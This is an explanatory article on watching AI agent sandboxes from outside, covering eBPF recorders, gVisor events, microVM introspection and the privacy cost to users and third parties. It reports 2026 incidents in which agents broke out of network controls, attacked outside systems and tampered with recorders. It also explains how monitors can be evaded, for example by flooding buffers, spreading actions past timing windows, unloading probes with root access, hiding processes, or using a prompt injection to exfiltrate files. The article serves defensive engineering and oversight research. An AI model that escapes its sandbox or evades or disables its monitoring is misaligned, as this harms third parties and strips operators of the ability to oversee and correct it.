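# Monitoring AI agent sandboxes from outside, and the privacy limits on operators

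## What an agent sandbox is, who runs it, and why it is watched from outside

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model uses the output to choose its next step. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. Their commands can delete files, install packages and open network connections, so people usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the commands can affect. The sandbox's operator runs the infrastructure under it and can record what happens inside from a position the agent does not control. This outside monitoring can reveal that an agent is doing something nobody asked for, but it can also expose the user's source code, passwords and messages to the operator's staff.

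### One task from start to finish

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task that shows the loop at work. A coding agent, which combined the Codex software with Z.ai's model GLM-5.3-Flash, received a bibliography of real and invented references and had to write the titles of the invented ones to a file. The model first proposed a shell command to print the bibliography and some instructions that came with the task. Codex ran the command in the sandbox and returned the output. The output was too long, so the model asked for a list of titles instead. It noticed three that looked generic and had Codex print their full entries, which had identifiers with odd prefixes. The model then wrote a few lines of Python to look up titles in Crossref, a public registry of scholarly publications, and tried two web search engines. It also tried a Google Scholar script that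 came with the instructions, but the script failed because a software library was missing. The model then gave up on outside confirmation and wrote the three suspect titles to the file, correctly identifying the invented references.

The model only produced text. Everything that touched a file or a network happened in the sandbox, where Codex was also running. Other products run the agent software elsewhere and send only the commands into the sandbox. Codex also logged the model's reasoning, the action and the result for each step. This log is called the trajectory, and it is the fullest account of a run that most users will see.

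### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or reach a network. Each such request is a system call. How much an operator can learn from the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) depends mostly on which kernel handles these calls.

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine, and the host's own kernel handles their system calls. An operator who records those calls in the host kernel can therefore see the agent's activity in readable form, including which programs it starts and which files it opens. The confinement tools that some coding agents use on laptops, such as Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, also leave programs on the host kernel. Sharing the kernel makes the isolation weaker. "If it's shared, it's vulnerable," the NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser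 told a panel, according to Superuser, a publication of the OpenInfra open-source community. A program that breaks out of a container reaches the host kernel, and from there it can move on to other people's workloads.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute in between. It is a user-space kernel, meaning an ordinary program that catches the system calls of the sandboxed software and answers most of them itself, turning to the host kernel for comparatively few. An operator recording in the host kernel therefore gets gVisor's requests, which correspond only loosely to the agent's. To get the agent's own, the operator has to record inside gVisor.

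A microVM goes further and gives the agent its own kernel, running on virtual hardware. The operating system inside is called the guest. A component of the host kernel called the hypervisor (KVM, for instance) isolates the guest, while a process called the virtual machine monitor, or VMM, builds the machine and serves its few devices. Firecracker is one such VMM, and Kata Containers is a project that runs each set of containers in a lightweight virtual machine. When a program in the guest opens a file, the guest kernel handles the call and the host kernel never receives it. The data that reaches the host is lower-level: blocks going to and from a virtual disk, network packets, and the guest's memory as raw bytes. A full virtual machine, such as one built with QEMU, has more emulated hardware but looks much the same from the host.

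NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine. This is good advice for containment, but it hides the most readable events, because the operator can no longer easily see system calls from the host. The stronger isolation can still fail. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points to escapes by agents from containers and from virtual machines, through misconfigurations and software bugs.

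### Who is involved

The user is the person or organisation whose task and data are in the sandbox. The AI company supplies the model and is often the operator too, for example when a developer gives a repository to a coding agent that the company hosts. If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider is a second operator, with its own hypervisor from which it can observe the sandbox. An employer that runs agents on its own servers is also an operator. The AI company does not control the sandbox in that case, but it still receives whatever file contents the agent software sends to the model, including any code the model needs to fix.

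A sandbox rarely contains only the user's own material. NVIDIA's guidance mentions files of access tokens, the directory where a developer keeps SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and proprietary source code. A working repository may also hold customer records in a test database, or colleagues' names and addresses in the change history. These third parties have no agreement with the operator and usually don't know the sandbox exists, and the user can hardly consent to monitoring on their behalf.

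### Where a recorder can sit, and what counts as outside

A recorder can go in six places, which differ in what data reaches them and in what an attacker would have to take over to make the record untrustworthy.

| Position | What the recorder receives | What must be compromised before the record fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The model's reasoning, tool calls and results | The agent software or the place where it keeps its log |
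| Guest kernel | System calls of every process in the virtual machine | The guest kernel |
| Host kernel | A container's system calls; for a virtual machine, mainly the calls of its VMM | The host kernel, which a container shares and a virtual machine does not |
| Hypervisor | The guest's memory and processor registers, as raw bytes | The hypervisor or the host around it |
| Separate hardware | Memory or device traffic that a card with its own processor can read | The card's own software, or the path that feeds it |
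| Network boundary | Connections, and their contents where the operator can decrypt them | The gateway machine, or the rule that all traffic must pass through it |

Monitoring is outside, as defined by the right-hand column, if it keeps working and its records stay intact even when everything inside the sandbox is compromised. If the agent controls the whole guest, including the kernel, a recorder in the guest kernel fails this test, and so does the log of any agent software running in the guest. The other four positions pass, but some are easier to defeat than others. An agent in a container needs only one kernel bug to reach the recorder in the host kernel, whereas an agent in a virtual machine also has to defeat the hypervisor or the VMM.

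Papers often describe a recorder as "outside" when they mean outside the agent, rather than outside the environment the agent runs in. Bühler and colleagues, for example, describe AgentSpy as observing the agent from outside the agent. This is accurate, since it records system calls without needing anything from Codex. But its recording tools run in the same Firecracker guest as the agent, and the system copies the records to the host only after the run ends. An agent that took over the guest kernel halfway through could reach the recorder and everything recorded up to then. The design is reasonable for its purpose, which includes auditing third-party instruction packages on the assumption that the agent software itself is benign, but its results are not evidence about an agent that attacks its own recorder.

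Abdollahi and colleagues take a stricter approach, which allows for the host itself being compromised. They group components into compromise domains, sets of components that would be compromised together. Their design puts the recorder in a second virtual machine, which the processor shields from both the agent and the host. They also distinguish two meanings of an "intact" record, that new entries can be trusted and that old ones survive. Once the recorder is compromised, nothing it writes can be trusted, but earlier entries can survive if they have already been copied to an append-only store elsewhere. Simpler designs can also benefit from copying. A recorder in the guest kernel is still inside the sandbox, but if it sends each entry to another machine at once, an attacker who arrives later cannot rewrite the entries already sent.

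### Why the trajectory is not enough

A trajectory records each tool call and its result, but not what happened in between. According to NVIDIA's guidance, this is because agent software can inspect a command before it starts but can't see what a subprocess does once it takes control. In the bibliography job, the trajectory shows the Python lookup as a single action, while the system-level record shows 35 connections to Crossref. That omission is harmless, but Bühler and colleagues give the example of a helper script that reads a user's SSH keys and uploads them. The trajectory would show one command, without the keys or the destination.

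The agent software compiles the trajectory from the data it handles, so the log is good evidence only while the agent cooperates. Some model providers also return the reasoning in encrypted form, so only the actions are readable. Kaiser, on the panel that Superuser reported, doubted that operators could rely on a sandboxed agent to report truthfully on itself. Janet Kuo, who maintains part of the Kubernetes cluster software at Google, concluded that logging should be "completely out of band", on a path that does not involve the agent.

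AI companies run automated monitors over what their agents think and do. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews a model's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can stop the conversation. It warns developers that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it, which can't happen to a monitor that reads only a list of outgoing connections. Anthropic tested new after-the-fact monitors on its past incidents and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

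Trajectories are still needed. In the same tests, Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. An outside record can establish that a program sent a file to some address, but not whether the user wanted it sent, because the user's instructions are in the conversation, which the trajectory records. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their own design cannot establish the intent behind an action that the policy permits.

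### The disclosures of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, much of this was a precaution against hypothetical risks. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

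Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, and in September it published an assessment of these and a fourth. In each, a Claude model was working on a hacking exercise and had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real third-party systems. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to access a security vendor's database.

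Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident because it covered only about 141,000 transcripts, from runs that the company believed could have had internet access. Another set of runs also had access, and the fourth incident occurred in that set. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no further case of similar severity. Much of this effort went into reconstructing which runs had reached the internet. A log of each run's connections, kept at the network boundary, would show this directly.

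OpenAI's larger round of disclosures began on September 23, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a Medicare statistics portal in June. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese complained that OpenAI gave no notification until September 10 and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI's review picked up the activity in mid-August. The company therefore took about two months to discover the access and most of another month to tell anyone affected. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations, though a notification does not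 by itself mean that a system was compromised.

The review behind those notices covers about 50 petabytes of records. It uses some 7,000 specialised processors, which OpenAI says costs over half a million dollars a day. Three rounds of AI review narrow the material before a human investigator looks at a case.

Abdollahi and colleagues note from audits that followed the incidents that some agents have disabled or altered recorders they could reach. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to do this. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

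### The view and what comes with it

Zahn points out that the agents under review at OpenAI came from its research environment, not from ChatGPT. An operator that searched its customers' sandboxes in the same way would be reading their work, and more detailed recording would expose more of it. A list of network addresses may reveal that someone's agent contacted a hospital, while the decrypted traffic may include the patient's file. The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read everything in the guest's memory, including keys and drafts. In a confidential VM, the processor protects the memory from the host, so the operator can't read it, whether to snoop or to monitor responsibly.

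Some projects monitor less. The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project that Kuo described to the panel follows the life cycle and operations of each sandbox from outside but does not inspect the agent's memory. This gives the user more privacy, but the operator would have to guess at much of what a script did between starting and stopping. How long an operator may keep its records is a separate legal question, but monitoring conflicts with privacy even before anything is stored. To learn whether a script opened a private key, an operator needs a record of the files that programs open, and that record also includes the name of every other file the user's work touched.

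## Recording processes, files and network calls from the host kernel

eBPF is a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. If a sandbox shares the host's kernel, its operator can use eBPF to record the programs that an agent starts, the files it opens and the addresses it connects to. The agent software doesn't have to cooperate or even keep a log, and some agents barely keep one. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked for standard operating-system protections in four agents of the OpenClaw type, which run on users' own machines and accept third-party extensions. Three had no system logging, and the fourth had it only in part.

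### From source code to a stream of records

Developers usually write an eBPF program in C and compile it to bytecode. A privileged process called the loader passes the bytecode to the kernel through the bpf system call, and the kernel's verifier rejects any program that it can't show to be safe. According to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier checks, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and that it accesses only valid memory. These checks protect the kernel from a faulty monitoring program but don't establish that the program records the right things.

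Next the loader attaches the program to a hook, a point in existing code where the program should run. A tracepoint is a hook that kernel developers put in the source, with documented fields. The tracepoint sched_process_exec, for example, fires when a process begins to run a new program. O'Reilly's *What Is eBPF, and Why Is It Important?* explains that a kprobe is a trap that can be set on almost any instruction in the kernel. Kprobes can trace internal functions that have no tracepoint, though a later kernel version may rename or remove those functions. A uprobe is the equivalent for ordinary programs. The kernel sets a trap at an offset in a program's file, and by default the trap fires in every process that runs that file.

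Kernel data structures also change between versions, so the field that holds a process's parent may move to a different offset. Cylab's *A Byte-wise Understanding of eBPF CO-RE* explains the usual fix, which uses a compact description of the kernel's types to patch the offsets when the program runs. The first eBPF recorder in Falco, an open-source security monitor, lacked this fix and needed a separate build for each kernel version. Falco dropped that recorder in May 2026.

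An eBPF program runs briefly and stores anything it needs later in maps, which are kernel data structures that ordinary processes can also read. One map might list the processes that belong to an agent, so that the program can ignore the others. The program usually sends finished records out through a special map called a ring buffer. It reserves space in the buffer, fills in the record and commits it, and a monitoring process outside the kernel then reads it.

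The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* lists preserving event order as one of the two reasons for the buffer's design. The older scheme had one buffer per processor, so if a process started on one processor and ended on another, the monitor could receive the end first. The ring buffer is shared across processors and delivers records in the order that BPF programs reserved space for them. When the buffer is full, a reservation fails immediately, so the agent's process continues but the event is not recorded.

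### One shell command, step by step

Suppose that an agent in a container uses curl, a common transfer tool, to upload a file called notes.txt to a web server. The shell first forks, which means that it makes a copy of itself, and the copy then executes curl. With made-up process numbers, the records might look like this:

| Step | Hook | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The shell forks | Tracepoint for new processes | Parent 4100 (bash), child 4107, time |
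| The child becomes curl | Tracepoint for new programs | Process 4107, path of curl, its arguments, including the file name and the server's name |
| curl opens the file | Probe on the open call | Process 4107, notes.txt, read-only, result: descriptor 5 |
| curl connects | Probe on the connect call | Process 4107, numeric network address, port 443, result |
| curl ends | Tracepoint for ending processes | Process 4107, exit status |

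The monitor has to add context to these records before they are useful. The path in the third row is relative to the directory the process was in. When curl reads from the file, the read call identifies it only by the number 5, so the monitor must keep track of which file that number refers to. The connect call has a numeric address but no host name. Here the name is in curl's arguments, but it would not appear in the arguments of a program that looked it up internally.

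The timing of the probe also matters, because a call's arguments are available at the start but its result only at the end. Cui and colleagues attach to the end, so that a file the agent failed to open isn't counted as read. Falco removed the start records for most calls to save work, and accidentally lost the exact path that a program had asked to execute, as opposed to the file that a symbolic link led to. Falco restored that path in January 2026.

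The complete sequence shows that one process opened notes.txt and then contacted a server. This is often enough to justify a closer look, but it doesn't prove that the file left the machine.

### Why containers are easy and microVMs are not

All of this works for a container because curl running inside one is an ordinary process on the host. Its process ID on the host usually differs from the one the agent sees inside the container. The monitor only has to add which container the process belongs to. Falco does this with a plugin that gets the container's ID, name and image from the software that manages containers.

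In a microVM, the same upload leaves none of the five records on the host, because the guest kernel handles curl's calls. A recorder in the host kernel captures only Firecracker's own calls, none of which has notes.txt as an argument. To get the missing records, the operator can run eBPF in the guest kernel, as AgentSpy does, but that puts the recorder inside the sandbox.

### gVisor's exported events

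gVisor falls between the two. Its substitute kernel is called the Sentry, and it can make only a restricted set of host calls, as gVisor's *Security Model* explains. Falco, which reads system calls in the host kernel, was therefore useless for gVisor sandboxes at first. Hiroki Suezawa, a security engineer at the Japanese company Mercari, said in an announcement by Sysdig, the company that created Falco, that the isolation had prevented Mercari from monitoring them.

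Since 2022 the Sentry has been able to report what it handles. *Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) gives the example of a compromised web server, where the attacker writes a script to a temporary directory and makes it executable. The server never does this in normal operation, so a process monitoring these reports raises an alert and can kill the container.

gVisor's *seccheck* (2025) lists 973 trace points, places in the Sentry's code that can emit an event. Every system call has a raw version with its number and six arguments, and many also have a version with named fields. The named version of "open" includes the path as text, which the raw arguments lack. Costlier details, such as the full path behind a descriptor or the data that a program reads and writes, stay off unless the operator asks for them.

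The documentation shows a trace of a shell that repeatedly runs "sleep 5". Process 1, named bash, calls fork, and the next event gives the child's process number, 110, and its start time. Process 110 then makes a request to execute the sleep program. The event for that request still has the process name bash because the new program hasn't loaded. The name sleep first appears in the following event, so a rule that looked for the process name "sleep" in the execution request would find nothing.

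The Sentry sends its events over a local socket to a process outside the sandbox, and one such process can serve every sandbox on the machine. An operator can turn on tracing while a sandbox is running, but only a session set up when the sandbox starts is sure to miss no events.

In gVisor's threat model the Sentry "is not trusted", so the receiving process must, according to gVisor, check every message as though an attacker had written it. Each sandbox gets its own socket, which stops a malicious sandbox from corrupting another's stream. But an agent that took over the Sentry could send false events or none at all, so the stream is not, strictly speaking, outside monitoring. Events that had already reached the monitor would survive. An operator could also watch the Sentry from the host kernel and investigate any calls outside its restricted set.

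gVisor's events are also less complete than those from the host kernel. Falco's developers deprecated their gVisor support in January 2026, citing this gap among their reasons, along with evidence that few people used the support, and removed it in May. Other products can still read events through gVisor's own interface, and the security company Upwind documents how to connect its agent.

### AgentSight: linking what a model said to what happened

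A list of system calls can't show why an agent opened a file. The distance between what a model was asked or said it would do and the system calls that followed is the intent-action gap. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to close it by recording both sides and matching them. (They call it a semantic gap, a term with an older and different meaning in research on virtual machines.)

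To read the encrypted traffic between the agent and the model, AgentSight places uprobes on two functions of the encryption library, SSL_write and SSL_read. A program passes readable text to SSL_write, so a probe there can copy the text before it is encrypted. SSL_read decrypts incoming data, and the readable text is available when the function returns. Model responses arrive in many small pieces, which AgentSight's monitoring process reassembles. The operator can therefore see full prompts as well as responses, which creates privacy problems.

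AgentSight records an agent's actions using the sched_process_exec tracepoint and kprobes on calls such as openat2, connect and execve. A busy machine produces far too many of these events to keep, so an eBPF filter in the kernel maintains a tree of the agent's process and its descendants and discards events from all other processes.

Three signals then connect a response to an action:

- **Process lineage:** the acting process descends from the agent.
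- **Time:** the action falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- **Argument matching:** a file name, address or command in the response also appears in the arguments of the call.

If a response tells the agent software to run a script called check.py, and a moment later a descendant of the agent starts Python with "check.py" as an argument, then lineage, timing and the matching name all link the process to the response. But if the script waits ten seconds and then opens a private key, the time window has closed and the key's name was never in the response. Only lineage is left, and it would connect the action equally well to anything else the agent did. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together establish causes "definitively", but their own description of this stage as heuristic seems more accurate.

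A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, then reads the combined trace and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

To measure the cost, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without (seconds) | With (seconds) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 | 132.33 | 3.4% |
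| Writing code | 22.54 | 23.64 | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 | 92.72 | 0.4% |

The mean overhead is 2.9%, which the paper reports as less than 3%, although one of the three tasks had an overhead of nearly 5%. I would not read much into any of these figures.

 

The experiment had three runs per condition and no published spread, so a one-second difference on the code-writing task could have come from slower responses by the model's servers. Parallel compilation presumably produces the most process and file events, yet it had the smallest overhead, which also suggests that the probes explain little of the difference. eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the documentation for the current software, reports the result as "less than 3% CPU overhead", although the experiment measured running time rather than CPU use.

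The security test was a single constructed attack. An agent had to clone and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent /etc/passwd, the system's list of user accounts, to a collection server, using a command that looked like a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page fetch to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. In another case, AgentSight detected an agent repeating the same faulty web search, and in a third, it showed six coding agents delaying each other because of locked files.

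These cases show that the method can work, but they can't provide a detection rate, and counting false alarms would require a set of ordinary sessions. An attacker who knew about the time window and spread the work over several minutes would be a harder test of the linking.

### Agent-Warden: following an agent's influence through files

On a long-lived machine, one process may write a file that an unrelated process reads much later. A process tree can't connect the two. Agent-Warden does so by giving every process and regular file a mark that is either on or off. The agent's process starts with the mark on, and four rules spread it:

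- A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it switches to another program.
- A marked process that successfully writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that successfully reads from a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent becomes marked.

The paper expresses this in Boolean algebra. For an event that goes from a source to a target, the target's new mark is its old mark OR the source's mark, and no rule turns a mark off.

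In the main test, the agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and Agent-Warden marked the file because the script had written to it. The mark remained after the script renamed the file with mv, because Agent-Warden attaches marks to the inode, the kernel's object for the file, rather than to the filename. A monitoring script on the same host, which the agent had not started, launched cat to read the renamed file. That read marked cat, and when cat ended, the monitoring script was marked too. Langfuse, a tool that logs what the agent application reports about itself, had no record of the monitoring script's involvement. In the same workload, Agent-Warden also linked the agent to a service that tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended.

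Cui and colleagues repeated the test 30 times per software version on each of two machines, and the full chain appeared every time. They designed the workload and knew the expected graph in advance, so this is evidence that the rules run reliably, but it doesn't show how useful the marks would be on a real agent's work.

The two versions differ in where they keep the marks. One keeps them in a map indexed by process number, which suits older kernels but needs explicit cleanup when a process ends. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's object for the process or file, so the mark disappears with the object. The second is tidier, but marks on files don't survive a reboot, and the kernel may discard them when memory runs short.

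Cui and colleagues measured the overhead over 90 rounds of a synthetic loop that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. On an x86 machine, the indexed map added 0.2% to the running time and the attached marks added 1.1%. On a slower ARM machine, each added 3.5%. The x86 results varied between rounds by more than the average overhead, so the 0.2% is hard to tell from zero. The loop never waits for a model, so a real agent would probably lose a smaller share of its time.

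Agent-Warden deliberately over-approximates causes. A parent process becomes marked when its marked child ends, even if it never looked at the child's output, because otherwise Agent-Warden would lose track of an agent that works through short-lived helpers. A process also becomes marked when it reads a marked file. If an agent adds one line to a shared log and a backup program later reads the log, the backup program and every file it writes from then on are marked, including copies of files the agent never touched. On a busy host, marks could spread so widely that they meant very little. After an incident, they are better for finding what an agent might have influenced than for deciding that it caused something.

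Agent-Warden's rules also miss real influence that passes through memory-mapped files, pipes, Unix sockets, shared memory or io_uring, a Linux interface for submitting file and network operations in batches.

### Four practical faults and what to do about them

**Lost events.** A full ring buffer loses events instead of slowing the agent down, so a burst of harmless activity can cause the monitor to miss a harmful action. An agent could create such a burst deliberately. Filtering in the kernel and using a larger buffer both help. The monitor should also count lost events and flag gaps for investigation. After a loss, Falco's May 2026 release can rebuild its record of current processes and open files from inside the kernel, but it can't recover a process that started and ended during the gap. In gVisor, the Sentry can retry a failed delivery before dropping the event, though too many retries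 noticeably delay the application.

Linux reuses the IDs of dead processes. If the agent ran a curl command as process 4107 and the monitor missed its exit, the monitor may attribute a later, unrelated process's activity to that command. Storing each process's start time with its ID solves this, and gVisor's events can include both, along with the container's ID. Agent-Warden avoids the problem by attaching its marks to the process object instead of the ID.

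The docker command starts a container by sending a request over a Unix socket to a background service, the Docker daemon. The new container's processes descend from the daemon's side of the process tree, so an agent with access to the socket can start work outside its own lineage. AgentSight's kernel filter, as the AgentSight paper describes it, would discard events from those processes before the tool could match them by time or argument, and Agent-Warden doesn't track Unix sockets. The simplest remedy is to keep the socket out of the sandbox. If an agent needs it, the operator can record each connection to the socket, match it with the daemon's log of new containers, and monitor those containers by ID.

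**Statically linked encryption libraries.** AgentSight's probes originally found SSL_write by name in a shared library. eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes how this stopped working when Claude Code became a single 213 MB program with its encryption library built in and all the function names removed. The developers analyzed the program with Claude Code's help. They knew it used Bun, an open-source JavaScript runtime, so they downloaded a build of Bun that still had its function names and searched Claude Code for the opening bytes of the same functions. SSL_read matched in one place, but SSL_write matched in 13. They chose the match 3,232 bytes after SSL_read, the same distance as in the named build, and attached the probes by offset.

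The developers then made two mistakes that anyone doing this could make. They filtered on the process name "claude", which captured nothing because the network traffic came from a thread called "HTTP Client". Then a 60-second recording contained no conversations because nobody had sent a new message while it ran, but the developers spent some time on a theory that Bun had a second encryption path. The next attempt captured 12 conversation requests, including prompts and access tokens.

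AgentSight now finds built-in libraries in several agents automatically, but not in Cursor, a code editor whose traffic it also can't interpret. Probes on OpenSSL also miss programs written in Go, because Go has its own encryption code, as the testing company Speedscale points out. An agent could also hide the contents of its traffic from these probes by using its own encryption code. The probe on connect would still record where the traffic went, and a network proxy is the other way to read the contents.

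### What each approach assumes about the kernel

| Approach | What must be sound | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | The host kernel, and for readable model traffic also an encryption library it recognises | Linux 4.1 or later with eBPF, preferably 5.0, and root access for the probes |
| Agent-Warden | The host kernel, the eBPF system and the process that loads the programs | Tested on Linux 6.8; one version is meant for older kernels |
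| gVisor's events | The Sentry, for new events to be true | gVisor as the sandbox, with a monitor outside it |
| ClawLess | gVisor, the hardware and in practice the host kernel | A user-space kernel combined with eBPF |

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) go beyond recording by translating written policies into rules about system calls. They assume that every agent will eventually turn malicious. One policy lets an agent read a sensitive file but from then on forbids it to send anything through an outbound connection. The rules also have to cover calls that do several things at once. For example, sendfile copies a file straight into a connection, so it needs permission both to read and to write. An eBPF program at the entry to every system call looks up the right rule and checks the arguments.

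Lu and colleagues report no evaluation of the system, and their trust assumptions are hard to reconcile. They assume an attacker might compromise the host kernel, yet the eBPF programs that check the rules run in it. They also assume that gVisor has no vulnerabilities, though they concede that all software has some. They argue for gVisor over a plain container partly by citing the number of vulnerabilities published over ten years, 37 for Docker and one for gVisor.

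AgentSight protects its recorder by running its probes with root privileges and the agent as a normal user. If a developer gives a coding agent root access to the host, the agent can stop the monitoring process and unload its eBPF programs with ordinary commands, without exploiting a vulnerability.

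## Reading a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor or separate hardware

An agent with root access inside a microVM can unload a recorder in the guest kernel with ordinary commands, but it can't remove the host's access to the guest's memory. In 2003, Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum of Stanford University proposed using this access by moving an intrusion detector out of the machine it protects and into the layer below. A detector on the network would also survive an intrusion, but it has little information about what happens inside the machine. They wanted a detector that had most of that information but that an intruder couldn't reach, even with control of the guest's kernel. They called the technique virtual machine introspection (VMI), or reading a virtual machine's memory and registers from outside to learn its state.

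The host gets raw bytes, so most of the work in virtual machine introspection (VMI) is finding the relevant ones and reconstructing processes and files from them.

### From a guest address to the VMM's memory

Programs in the guest use guest virtual addresses. The guest kernel keeps page tables that map these to guest physical addresses, which the guest treats as positions in real RAM. On KVM, that RAM is actually a region of the VMM's own memory, as *Inside Out* (Teguia, Duval and colleagues, 2026) explains. A monitor that can read the VMM's memory must therefore translate each guest virtual address to a guest physical address, and then to a location in the VMM's memory.

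Suppose that the guest divides its memory into pages of 4,096 bytes, and the monitor wants the byte at guest virtual address 20,580.

1. Virtual page 5 starts at 5 × 4,096 = 20,480, so the byte is 100 bytes into page 5.
2. The monitor looks up page 5 in the guest's page table. If the entry points to guest physical page 9, the guest physical address is 9 × 4,096 + 100 = 36,964.
3. The monitor adds the address where the guest's RAM begins in the VMM's memory. If that is 4,096,000, the byte is at 4,132,964.

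Real addresses are much longer, and the VMM may hold the guest's RAM in several pieces with different starting points. The page table is also a tree with several levels. A processor register called cr3 holds the address of its root, and the rest of the tree is in guest memory, where the monitor can follow it. (When the guest itself runs, the processor uses another table to go from guest physical addresses to the machine's actual RAM. A monitor that works through the VMM can ignore that table.)

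The Linux kernel maps physical memory at a constant offset, so a monitor can translate addresses for much of the kernel's own data with one subtraction instead of walking the page-table tree. Teguia and colleagues measured 45 nanoseconds for this translation and 85 for regions that need the full walk. If the guest randomises its kernel's position when it boots, as many Linux systems do, the monitor has to work out the shift first.

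### Listing the guest's processes

For each process, Linux keeps a record called a task_struct, which holds the process's ID, its name and pointers to related records. The task_structs form a circular list. The first is init_task, and its address is in the symbol table that comes with a kernel build.

In an imaginary kernel, init_task is at address 50,000, and each record has its list pointer at offset 1,000, its process number at offset 1,100 and its name at offset 1,500. The monitor reads the pointer at 51,000 and gets 73,000. Linux list pointers lead to the pointer field of the next record, not to its beginning, so the monitor subtracts 1,000 and finds that the next record begins at 72,000. It reads the process number at 73,100 and the name at 73,500, which might be 1 and "init". Then it follows the pointer at 73,000 and continues until a pointer leads back to 51,000. Each read needs the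 address translation described above.

If the agent is running the curl upload from the earlier example, the monitor will find curl's record on this walk. Another pointer in the record leads to the process's open files, so the monitor can also find notes.txt. Once curl ends, the kernel removes its record from the list, so it won't appear in later walks. This kind of VMI shows only the guest's current state, so the operator has to read memory repeatedly to build a history.

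### The semantic gap, and trusting the guest again

The semantic gap is the distance between the raw bytes a hypervisor reads and operating-system objects such as processes and files. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, divides it into two problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering work of building tools that can interpret the bytes. The strong semantic gap is the problem of interpreting them correctly when the guest's operating system is hostile.

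The engineering is tedious. One study cited in the survey found 29,488 core data structures of 231 types in a running Linux kernel. Their layout can change with a new kernel version, released every two or three months, or with a different compiler. Tool builders therefore extract the field offsets automatically, from source code or by observing a trusted copy of the system. Jain and colleagues considered this problem solved. Extracting the offsets should be easier still for an AI company that builds its own sandbox images, because it can get them from the guest kernel's build.

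A hostile guest can hide processes from the monitor. Linux uses one data structure to list processes and another to schedule them. A rootkit, malicious software that hides in the kernel, can remove a process from the list and leave it in the scheduler, so the process keeps running but the walk from init_task never reaches it. The monitor can respond by scanning all of memory for anything that resembles a task record, or by checking whether the page tables in use belong to a listed process. But the rootkit can then run as an extra thread inside a harmless process. A cruder attack, which requires altering the kernel's code, is to swap two fields in the task record so that the monitor reads one field's value at the offset where it expects the other's.

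Jain and colleagues found that all existing solutions implicitly relied on the guest operating system being benign, although introspection is often used because the guest may be compromised. Reading the guest's memory counts as outside monitoring, since nothing inside the guest can stop the hypervisor from doing it. But the process list that a tool derives from that memory may not count, because it depends on the guest's kernel having kept accurate records.

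How easily an agent can falsify the process list depends largely on its privileges. An agent running as an ordinary user would have to exploit a kernel bug, while one with root access can often just load a kernel module. The operator can close that route by building the guest kernel without module support. It can also have the hypervisor make the kernel's code read-only, which Jain and colleagues treat as a precondition for the introspection methods they survey. An attacker with a kernel bug could still change the kernel's data.

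### Periodic reading, traps and the price of a pause

The simplest monitor reads memory at intervals. Jain and colleagues describe one that took 50 milliseconds per scan and scanned every five seconds, which kept its overhead to 1%. At that interval, an upload lasting half a second would have only about a one in ten chance of overlapping with a scan. Software that can predict the scans can evade them more reliably by undoing its changes just before each one.

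Alternatively, the hypervisor can make chosen events stop the guest. It can remove write permission from a page of guest memory, so that the next attempt to write there hands control to the hypervisor, which can refuse the write. All the systems in the survey that prevented attacks, rather than detecting them afterwards, relied on some form of memory protection. But this protection covers a whole page, and Linux often keeps function pointers that should never change on the same page as fields that change constantly, such as a file's size. Most of the stops are therefore caused by writes to data that didn't need protection. Traps on process starts and file opens would give an operator something closer to an eBPF record, but each event would interrupt the guest.

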